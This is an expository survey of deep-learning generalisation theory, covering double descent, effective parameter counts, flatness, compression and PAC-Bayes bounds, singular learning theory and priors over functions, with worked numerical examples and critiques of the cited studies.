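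A useful second descent requires features that share structure. Hastie and colleagues analyse a case in which each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that also determine the label. Every new feature adds information about those variables, much as extra thermometers help to measure one temperature. The signal lies along the directions in which the features vary most, and for natural settings, error keeps falling as p grows. In an intermediate case, the first p features leave out part of the signal. Adding features recovers some of the missing signal, and the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold, but error rises again if p grows too large.

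### Regularisation and benign overfitting

Ridge regression adds λ‖b‖² to the squared training error, where b is the fitted coefficient vector, so it no longer fits the training data exactly but has smaller coefficients. The last column of the table has no peak. Hastie and colleagues prove that for isotropic features, ridge regression with the best penalty beats minimum-norm regression at every ratio of features to examples, and that cross-validation can find that penalty. When part of the signal is missing from the features, well-tuned ridge regression can have its lowest error near p = n, where the unpenalised fit has its highest. The peak therefore results from fitting noisy labels exactly, and a well-chosen penalty can remove it even when there are as many parameters as examples.

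With hidden variables and very many features, however, the best penalty shrinks to zero, and the exact fit is as good as any ridge fit. Overfitting is called benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts nearly as well as possible. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found when this happens in minimum-norm regression. Their condition concerns the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the features along their principal directions. Let k be the smallest number of leading directions for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n·λₖ₊₁. Overfitting is benign if three quantities all approach zero as n grows:

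- (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)/(nλ₁), so that the total variance is not too large compared with the strongest direction;
- k/n, so that there are few strong directions compared with examples;
- n/R, where R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …) is roughly the number of weak directions, so that there are far more of them than examples.

If a dataset has 100 examples, with five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, then k = 5, R = 10,000, and the three quantities are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01. The model learns the signal from the five strong directions and fits the noise with the 10,000 weak ones, each of which barely affects a new prediction. If the weak directions also had variance 1, the first quantity would be 100, and the model would lose nearly all of the signal, as in the last row of the table. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose features change during training.

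### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the second descent in simple models is consistent with the textbook curve, because the horizontal axis of the usual plot combines two different ways of adding parameters.

This is easiest to see with decision trees, which Belkin and colleagues had also tested. A tree sorts examples into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. A single tree cannot have more leaves than examples, so Belkin and colleagues grew one tree to full size and then added parameters by averaging more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, test error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves, and adding trees only lowered it. The double-descent curve appeared when they plotted the increase in leaves followed by the increase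 in trees. The same happened with boosting, which adds small trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. There the original experiment had switched from adding rounds of correction to averaging several boosted models.

In linear regression the switch is harder to spot, because every new parameter is one more feature. Curth and colleagues prove that minimum-norm regression with p > n makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step finds n principal directions of the features without using the labels, and the second fits an ordinary regression on those directions, with n coefficients. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Beyond that, the number of coefficients stays at n, and a new feature only improves the directions they apply to.

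If this account is right, moving the switch should move the peak. Curth and colleagues shifted or removed the peak by fitting fewer than n directions and adding extra features earlier. They also produced several peaks, some beyond p = n, by switching back and forth. A second descent occurred even in models that never fitted the training data exactly, so interpolation can't be its cause.

These results are consistent with the calculations of Hastie and colleagues. Belkin and colleagues describe the second descent as a search for smoother functions in a larger class, while Curth and colleagues describe it as fitting a model of fixed size with better inputs. For linear regression, both describe the same solution. But the experiments refute the idea that the error falls because the model has become more complex.

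### Counting parameters on unseen inputs

To put all these models on one scale, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, ŝ₁y₁ + … + ŝₙyₙ, with weights that depend on the input. Statisticians call such a method a smoother. Its effective number of parameters on a set of inputs is

p_eff = n × the average of (ŝ₁² + … + ŝₙ²) over those inputs.

With 100 training examples, a model that always predicts their average label has weights of 1/100 and one effective parameter. A model that averages the five nearest examples has five weights of 1/5, whose squares add up to 0.2, so it has 0.2 × 100 = 20 effective parameters. A model that copies the nearest example's label has 100. In ordinary regression with p < n, the effective number of parameters on the training inputs is exactly p.

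The effective number of parameters can differ greatly between training inputs and new ones. A linear smoother that fits every training label exactly predicts each training input's own label, so its count on the training inputs is n, however many features it has. On new inputs the count can be higher or lower. In the isotropic example, the count on new inputs is 102 with 50 features, 1,111 with 110 and 11 with 1,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the count on new inputs, the curves for trees, boosting and regression all became roughly U-shaped.

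This result partly follows from how the measure is defined. With fixed weights ŝ, the sum of their squares is the variance of a prediction when the noise has variance 1, so in linear regression the count is n times the variance column of the table and must peak where the variance does. The count does not measure bias, so the 1,000-feature model has 11 effective parameters even though its error is close to that of predicting zero. Calculating the count does not require test labels, however, so it may help in choosing between models that all fit the training data. In a small test with boosting, interpolating models with lower counts tended to have lower test error, though Curth and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

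Another reason statisticians overlooked double descent is that they often judged a model by its predictions of fresh, noisy labels at the training inputs rather than at new ones. All interpolating models make the same predictions at the training inputs, so their errors there are equal and no second descent is possible.

Curth and colleagues left out neural networks, partly because a network's output is not obviously a weighted sum of training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) later took up this problem in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. With squared loss, each small step of gradient descent changes the network's prediction by approximately a weighted sum of the current errors on the training examples. Adding up these changes gives approximate weights on the labels for the fully trained network. On a task with 1,000 handwritten digits, the approximation error was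 negligible at small step sizes.

Jeffares and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and reproduced double descent. As the networks grew, their effective number of parameters on the training images kept rising, but on test images it fell past the threshold. The two counts also diverged during grokking, in which a network's test error improves long after it has fitted its training data. This is good evidence that larger networks can learn simpler functions, at least by this measure. It bears less on the two-axis explanation, since widening a network involves no obvious switch from one kind of parameter to another. The method requires small steps, and computing the weights would probably take too much computation for very large networks.

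### Effective dimensionality

An older measure asks how many directions in parameter space the data determine. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along one direction. Where the curvature is high, even a small change in the weights spoils the fit, so the data fix the weights precisely in that direction. Where it is near zero, the weights can move freely. The effective dimensionality is

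N_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

where α > 0 sets how much curvature counts as high. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 and α = 1, the four terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, so the model has about 2.4 effective parameters out of 4. The formula has a Bayesian meaning, which David MacKay developed for neural networks in 1992. If a bell-curve prior gives each parameter a variance of 1/α, the data reduce the variance along direction i to 1/(λᵢ + α), and λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) is the share of the original uncertainty that they remove. The answer depends on α: the same eigenvalues give 1.5 effective parameters with α = 10 and 3.9 with α = 0.001.

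*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) used effective dimensionality to study double descent in ResNet-18s of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. As width increased, test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the networks were wide enough to bring training loss close to zero, their effective dimensionality tracked test loss, although it was calculated from training data alone. Maddox and colleagues also varied the width and depth of convolutional networks separately. Among those with low training loss, wide, shallow networks had higher effective dimensionality and higher test loss than deeper ones. The measure could therefore distinguish between networks with the same number of parameters.

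Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in the simplest case, linear regression without a penalty. There, α approaches zero and N_eff becomes the number of nonzero eigenvalues, the smaller of n and p. In the isotropic example, N_eff equals 100 at both p = 110 and p = 1,000, while the variance falls from 11 to 0.11. N_eff describes how the model fits its training data, but the second descent depends on how the model behaves on new inputs.

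Curvature can also fall for reasons unrelated to complexity. With the usual loss for two-class classification, the curvature with respect to the network's output is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network gives the correct label. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the curvature from 0.09 to about 0.001 without changing any predicted label. A wide network can therefore have fewer effective parameters just because it fits its training data more confidently. Maddox and colleagues found that effective dimensionality is a good predictor for the networks they tested, but their experiments don't explain why.

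### Flatness and rescaled weights

Effective dimensionality is one of several measures based on flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Since the 1990s researchers have argued that flat minima generalise better, partly because their weights can be specified less precisely and so take fewer bits to describe.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, objected that flatness depends on how the network is parameterised. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by the same positive number changes the curvature but not the function. Suppose a single unit computes a × max(0, wx), and the only training example has x = 1 and label 1. Near its minimum the loss is (aw − 1)², and at the minimum the eigenvalues of its Hessian are 0 and 2(a²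 + w²). The larger eigenvalue is 4 at a = w = 1 and about 200 at w = 10 and a = 0.1, although the unit gives the same output for every input. With α = 100, the effective dimensionality rises from 0.04 to 0.67. Rescaling can therefore make any such minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions or its test error.

Maddox and colleagues accept that their measure changes under rescaling, so they compare only networks with the same parametrisation, which they note is usual in practice. But both settings in the example above belong to the same network, so fixing the architecture does not by itself rule the example out. This restriction is enough only if training does not produce such lopsided weights, or produces them to a similar degree in every network compared. That is plausible for networks trained in the same way, but it makes flatness an empirical rule about the results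 of training rather than a property of the function.

Another reply is to change the measure of flatness. Multiplying the curvature for each weight by the square of that weight removes the effect in the example, since w² × 2a² equals 2 at both settings. One can also define flatness by functions instead of weights. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, consider all predictors whose losses are close to those of the trained one, and measure the probability that a prior chosen in advance gives to this neighbourhood. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same neighbourhood, so rescaling does not change the result. However, the result depends on the prior, and the full definition of the distance between predictors also depends on unseen data. The local learning coefficient, which the next section covers, avoids the objection by measuring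 how the volume of good weights shrinks.

### Riemannian dimension

Li and Xu turn this idea into a new complexity measure for trained networks, the Riemannian dimension, which depends on how many directions the features in each layer occupy. A layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has d_in × d_out weights. If the incoming features vary noticeably in only r directions, about (d_in + d_out) × r numbers matter. Of these, d_in × r specify the directions and d_out × r specify what the layer does with them. The Riemannian dimension is the sum of these terms over all layers, with logarithmic factors. Apart from such factors, the gap between training and test error is at most of the order of √(dimension/n).

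The simplified formula can give a parameter count much smaller than the number of entries in the weight matrix. In the widest fully connected network that Li and Xu trained on MNIST, one layer of 4,096 features had an effective rank r of 22. A weight matrix from this layer to another of the same width has 16.8 million entries, but the formula gives a count of only about 180,000.

As Li and Xu widened this network's variable hidden layers from 64 to 4,096 units, the parameter count grew from 6 million to 115 million and the Riemannian dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million. The gap between training and test error stayed between 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points, with no clear trend, so there was little variation on MNIST for the measure to explain. ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10 were a better test of the measure.

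| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Gap between training and test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.5 points |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 10.0 million | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 6.3 million | 6.3 points |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 5.2 million | 6.4 points |
| ResNet-74 | 1.14 million | 3.2 million | 6.2 points |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 2.6 million | 5.8 points |

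The measure falls as the networks get deeper, except at ResNet-32, and the gap mostly shrinks too. For the deepest network, the measure is also about a thousand times smaller than the estimated VC dimension. But the six networks differ mainly in depth, so any quantity that falls with depth would match the gap about as well.

The absolute values are still too high to guarantee anything. For ResNet-110, the Riemannian dimension exceeds the parameter count, and with 50,000 training images √(2.6 million/50,000) is about 7, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem covers only fully connected networks, not ResNets. Computing the bound from training data alone requires a further condition on the learned features, and Li and Xu leave open the problem of showing when that condition holds.

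Another weakness of the ResNet results is that the effective rank in the three deepest networks is zero even for the input images, which do vary. Before counting directions, Li and Xu scale the features by the norms of the weights in all later layers. In these networks, the scaling must have pushed every direction of the input below the cut-off. Part of the fall in effective rank with depth may therefore come from this scaling rather than from simpler features.

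## Complexity as description length

A large network has a short description if a short program can reproduce its weights. The initial weights are the easiest case. A pseudorandom generator turns a single number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The generator, the seed and a description of the architecture are enough to rebuild all 11 million initial weights of a ResNet-18. Together they take up a few kilobytes at most, while listing the weights at 32 bits each takes 44 megabytes. Training changes the weights, so the length of a trained network's description depends on how compactly someone can write down the change.

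Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a function in a code fixed in advance. If the code is a programming language, the length of the shortest program that computes a function h is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(h). Switching to another language changes K(h) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every function, but the length of any program that computes h is an upper limit on K(h). In practice, researchers use the size of a compressed file as an estimate.

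### A bound for the function that training finds

Short descriptions matter for prediction because of a decades-old theorem, the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, choose a probability P(h) for every function h in a countable class, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every function in the class satisfies

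test error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a single function h fixed in advance, the chance that test error exceeds training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). If t is the square root above, this bound equals δP(h). Adding the bounds over all functions gives at most δ, because the P(h) add up to at most 1.

VC and Rademacher bounds allow the same gap between training and test error for every function in the class, so they are useless for a class that can fit random labels. In the countable-hypothesis bound, the gap depends on the prior probability of the function that training finds. The class can also contain functions that memorise noise, but they affect the bound only by using up some of the total probability. Wilson points out that the prior need not be true and that training need not use it, since a poor choice merely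 loosens the bound. But the prior must not depend on the training data, because otherwise one could give probability 1 to whatever function training found.

A binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another supplies a suitable prior. The values 2^(−length) then sum to at most 1, so P(h) can be set to 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the codeword for h. This makes ln 1/P(h) equal to the length times ln 2. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound gives the following:

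| Description of the network | Bits | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 million weights at 32 bits each | 352 million | 49 |
| A 5-kilobyte file | 41,000 | 0.53 |
| A 1-kilobyte file | 8,200 | 0.24 |

A bound of 49 is vacuous, but for a network with a 5-kilobyte description and few training errors, the bound guarantees better performance than guessing at this confidence level. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so it affects the bound only if extra parameters make the description longer.

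### Distributions over weights

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the same idea to a distribution over networks instead of a single one. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a standard version. For any distribution Q, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

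Both averages are over networks drawn at random from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over those draws, and it grows as Q becomes more concentrated than the prior P.

Suppose a network has one weight, the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, and every value in some interval of width 1/8 fits the data equally well. If Q is uniform over that interval, its divergence from the prior is ln(2 ÷ 1/8) = ln 16, or 4 bits, compared with 32 bits for writing down one exact value. Fewer bits are needed because any value in the interval will do. A generalisation bound based on this divergence turns the old argument for flat minima into a guarantee.

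In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with random weights. According to Lotfi and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy started from a solution found by SGD and searched for a distribution that covered a large volume of low-loss weights around it. On a two-class version of MNIST, they guaranteed an error of at most 16.1%. The guarantee applies to a network with weights freshly drawn from this distribution, so it does not directly cover the SGD solution.

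### Networks that fit in a kilobyte

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied standard compression software to trained networks and obtained the first non-vacuous generalization guarantees for problems of practical size. On ImageNet, the bound on test error was 96.5%, while random guessing among the 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9%. The compressed network took up 358 kilobytes. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that compressing the network to about a tenth of that size would give a sharp bound.

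Lotfi and colleagues got much smaller files by restricting training from the start. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Aw

where θ₀ holds the random initial weights, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of d numbers. Training adjusts only w. Seeds reproduce θ₀ and A, so the file needs to store only w. Lotfi and colleagues also rounded each entry of w to one of a few learned values, and gave the more common values shorter codewords. Their best network for CIFAR-10 used d = 3,500 and seven values. Even with codewords of equal length, 3,500 choices among seven values take 3,500 × log₂ 7, or about 9,800 bits, which is 1.2 kilobytes.

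The table gives their bounds at 95% confidence. FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on test error | Bound with a prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 44.4% |

Wilson cites the 16.6% bound as evidence that these guarantees can be surprisingly tight. The bound is valid, but compression contributes nothing to it. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the images, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound from the remaining 20%. The best value of d was zero, so the final network was the one they started with. This amounts to testing a finished network on 10,000 held-out images, for which Hoeffding's inequality alone adds only about 1.2 percentage points to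 the measured error. Lotfi and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that only a prior chosen without the training data can help to explain learning. For CIFAR-10, such a prior gives a bound of 58.2%.

A prior can legitimately use other data. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet instead of from random weights, the CIFAR-10 bound fell to 35.1%, with a file of 1.0 kilobyte. The file describes only the difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, so the bound accounts for what fine-tuning adds but does not explain why the pretrained features were useful.

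### Random labels need long descriptions

Unlike parameter counts and Rademacher complexity, description length distinguishes true labels from random ones. Listing CIFAR-10's training labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or 20.3 kilobytes. There are far fewer short descriptions than labellings, so at most one labelling in 2^(c−1) has a description c bits shorter than the plain list. Random labels are therefore almost certain to be incompressible. A network that fits them perfectly describes them to anyone who has the images, so its file must take up about 20.3 kilobytes. The countable-hypothesis bound then adds 1.07 to the training error, which guarantees nothing because error cannot exceed 1.

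The best network that Lotfi and colleagues found for the true labels took 8.6 kilobytes, including the bits needed to recover every label from its predictions. The labels of real photographs therefore have a lot of structure that a network can use.

The method also distinguishes between architectures with the same number of parameters. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with a fully connected network, each with about 500,000 parameters. On ordinary images, the convolutional network had the shorter description and the better bound. After they shuffled the pixels, its description became much longer and its bound was worse than that of the fully connected network, which does not rely on the arrangement of the pixels.

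### Language models

Bounds for language models limit the expected loss per token rather than an error rate. Wilson reports that a series of papers by Lotfi, Finzi and others between 2023 and 2025 adapted the theory to language models, with informative results for models of up to billions of parameters. These papers had to account for the dependence between tokens in a text, because the basic theorem assumes independent examples. They also had to handle the usual loss, which has no upper limit because it becomes infinite if a model gives the correct token a probability of zero.

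Mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions can cap an otherwise unlimited loss. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least one in 1.5 million, and the loss cannot exceed 14.2 nats. The square-root term in the bound must then be multiplied by roughly the range of the loss.

Such bounds can work without extreme compression when the training data is much larger than the stored model. For example, the Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If 4 bits per weight were enough to store it and the tokens were independent, the square-root term would be about 0.095, and the bound would add about 1.3 nats per token to the training loss. Uniform guessing has a loss of 11.9 nats, so the bound would still be informative. Real tokens are not independent, so this calculation only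 illustrates the scale, and a proper bound needs a different proof.

Wilson adds that the most recent of these bounds are consistent with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. All the bounds concern predicting text from the same source as the training text. They do not guarantee that a model's answers are true or that it will perform well on other tasks.

### From bits to volume

The example with a single weight measured description length by the share of the prior's range that fits the data. The same works for a whole network: if a fraction V of the allowed weights is good enough, it takes about log₂(1/V) bits to pick out that region. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, describes how this region shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

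V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. If we count only weights close to a particular trained network, λ is that network's local learning coefficient. A low λ means that the volume of good weights shrinks slowly.

In a regular model with d parameters, the good region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If a parameter has no effect on the output, the region's width in that direction does not depend on ε, which lowers λ by one half.

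The model y = abx has two weights and computes a line of slope ab. Suppose the true output is 0 for every input and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The loss is then a²b², which is zero if either weight is zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross. A regular model with loss a² + b² has zero loss only when both weights are zero. The table gives the share of the square with a and b between −1 and 1 in which each loss is below ε, and the corresponding number of bits.

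| ε | a²b² < ε | Bits | a² + b² < ε | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 1.6 | 0.8% | 7.0 |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 4.2 | 0.008% | 13.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.8% | 7.0 | 0.00008% | 20.3 |

The exact share for the cross is √ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. For the regular model the share is πε/4, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 takes another 6.6 bits in the regular model, but fewer than 3 in the model y = abx.

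At a = b = 0, the Hessian of a²b² is zero in every direction, so curvature alone would give an effective dimensionality of zero, even though the data do restrict the weights. The learning coefficient also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness, because rescaling a ReLU unit can change c but not the exponent λ.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn the volume law into a description length. They imagine a sender who first transmits a function from the model and then uses it to encode the data. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of functions, and give shorter codewords to functions that occupy more of the weight space. With n observations, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n are undetectable, so the best grid has a tolerance ε proportional to 1/n. Putting this into the volume law gives a total cost, beyond that of a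 code based on the true distribution, of

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the leading term is BIC's penalty of (d/2) ln n. For other models, the leading term is λ ln n. With 10,000 observations, BIC's penalty for the two weights in y = abx is 9.2 nats, while the corrected penalty is 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 nats, ignoring the bounded term.

The theorem assumes independent observations and a finite set of possible outcomes. It also requires that some setting of the weights gives the true distribution exactly, which is unlikely for a model of human language.

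### Estimating λ in real networks

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers instead sample weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the training loss, β sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ keeps it close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

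We can see why this works by ignoring the multiplicity and the pull towards w*. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the density of weights at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting that density by exp(−nβε) gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. In practice, the samples come from gradient descent with random noise added at every step.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Their theory predicts that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. For each training checkpoint, they found the smallest number of evenly spaced values to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and the relation was close to linear over long stretches of training, with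 R² of at least 0.98.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimated λ and the required precision both rose during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting precision against training steps gives similar curves, so almost any quantity that rises steadily during training might fit well. The straight lines also leave out some stages, and they describe the number of values, whereas the formula predicts a straight line for the logarithm of that number. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the tolerable compression mostly fell as λ rose, but levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads, a component of these models, gave results too irregular to compare.

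The estimates cannot be checked for large transformers, because nobody knows the true λ. The theory behind the sampler does not cover all neural networks. The choice of β affects the estimates, although it should not, and the only theoretically justified value gave unstable results. The term that keeps the sampler near w* also uses Euclidean distance between weights, so rescaling a ReLU unit can change the estimate even though it cannot change λ. Comparisons between similar networks are therefore more credible than the absolute values.

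### Does this theory explain deep learning?

Wilson argues that harmless overfitting, double descent and the success of very large networks are neither peculiar to deep learning nor especially mysterious, because countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds already cover them. He attributes all three to soft inductive biases, which allow every function but prefer some to others that fit equally well, unlike restriction biases, which exclude some functions. Examples include a polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher powers and a network that training encourages, but does not force, to treat rotated inputs alike. Wilson reports that such networks often matched ones with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data were only approximately symmetric.

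The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, which predicts using every possible program and gives exponentially more weight to shorter ones. It has no limit on the number of parameters, but this weighting prevents it from overfitting badly. No computer can carry it out exactly.

Wilson is right that the ability of networks to memorise random labels does not refute statistical theory. The 20.3-kilobyte calculation shows how one bound can be useful for true labels and useless for random ones. However, the bound guarantees that a network with few training errors and a short description will predict well regardless of how it was found, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent should arrive at such a network. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

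*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training behaves as if it were minimising the total length of a two-part description. Describing a function takes L bits, and its imperfect predictions add D bits for each of N training labels. Suppose a crude shortcut has L = 1,000 and D = 0.5, and a better rule has L = 5,000 and D = 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total until N reaches 10,000, after which the better rule does.

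Marty and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image showed where the example came from, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. The theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when data are scarce and on shape when there are more. With enough data, they may turn to the watermarks, which can make them fail on examples from a new source. Marty and colleagues report that the networks switched between clues in the same order as an ideal compressor. If this holds more widely, it describes which solutions training tends to produce, although the mechanism would still need an explanation. The result also shows that a short description does not prevent failure when the test data come from a different source,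 a case that the bounds exclude by assumption.

### Bounds for a compressed copy

A compression bound covers the compressed network, which may differ from the one engineers use. The linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter shows how large the difference can be. Its few signal coordinates have a short description and would predict well alone, but it has memorised noise in a thousand coordinates for every training example. Even at one bit per coordinate, describing that noise would add about 19 to the bound. Deleting the noise produces a different classifier, and the good guarantee applies only to that one.

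Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found a similar problem when they separated the two terms of Lotfi and colleagues' bound. Unlike ordinary deep networks, the compressed ones made many training errors. This training error accounted for most of the bound, and it rose towards the test error as the training set grew. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound mainly measures the quality of the compression scheme. The guarantee remains valid, but their objection weakens the claim that compression alone explains why the original network generalises.

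The evidence on network size is also mixed. Wilson says that larger networks take less memory to store after training, and that recent bounds improve with size. In experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, the compressed size rose slowly as networks got wider, and the best CIFAR-10 bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training images. Larger networks did better when Lotfi and colleagues counted the length of the network and the labels together. They suspect that better compression methods might remove the conflict.

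### A low λ is not enough

Singular learning theory has a related gap. It measures which functions a model favours, but those functions need not be useful. For example, the single-weight models y = a³x and y = (1 − a³)x can both produce a line of any slope. In the first model, the function y = 0 has a loss of a⁶ around a = 0, so its λ is 1/6, while the function y = x has a λ of 1/2. In the second, these values are reversed.

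Watanabe showed that the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner falls as λ/n, where λ depends on the true function. The model y = a³x therefore learns faster than its counterpart if the true function is y = 0, and slower if it is y = x. The theory gives the learning speed in both cases, but it does not determine which model better suits real data. To explain why deep networks generalise, we would also have to show that the functions behind real data have a low λ in the architectures people use. A defender of the theory can reply that λ is still worth measuring because it tracks how a network's complexity changes during training.

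### A PAC-Bayes bound on functions

The PAC-Bayes formula can also measure a network's inductive bias directly, without compressing any weights. Let P be the distribution of networks with random weights, and let Q be the same distribution restricted to networks that fit every training label. If a fraction F of random networks fit every label, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/F). Networks in Q have zero training error, so the bound depends only on F, n and δ.

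With two classes and many examples, if random networks matched the labels no more often than coin flips, F would be 2^(−n) and the bound would be about 0.59, which is worse than guessing. If F were 2^(−n/10), the bound would be about 0.19. An architecture therefore gets a good guarantee on a dataset if networks with random weights fit the labels far more often than chance.

Zhang and Louis tested a bound of this kind for a ResNet-50 on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and fell with the test error as the training set grew. It also rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure they computed from the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three datasets.

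The function-based bound has limits too. Zhang and Louis estimated F with a Gaussian process, which leaves out the features a network learns and any effect of the optimiser. The guarantee also applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, which may not behave like one that gradient descent finds. But the bound ties generalisation to how often random weights produce each function, a quantity that exists before training begins.

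## How random initial weights define a distribution over functions

Each random draw of a network's weights gives a function, and some functions come up far more often than others. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Mingard and colleagues write it as

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

where p(θ) is the distribution of the initial weights, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the weights θ give the function f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of parameter space, weighted by p, that the parameter–function map sends to f. (If outputs can be any real number, a single function usually has probability zero, and only sets of functions have useful probabilities.)

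### A prior worked out by hand

Suppose a single unit has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and gives the label 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, a copy of the input, and the opposite of the input. The values of w and b are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The label at x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the label at x = 1 on the sign of w + b. These two numbers have a correlation of 0.71, because b contributes to both. Two bell-curve variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 75% here. The two constant functions therefore have a probability of 3/8 each, and the other two have 1/8 each. Changing the spread of b changes the prior:

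| Standard deviation of b | Constant functions (together) | Copy and opposite (together) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 47% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |

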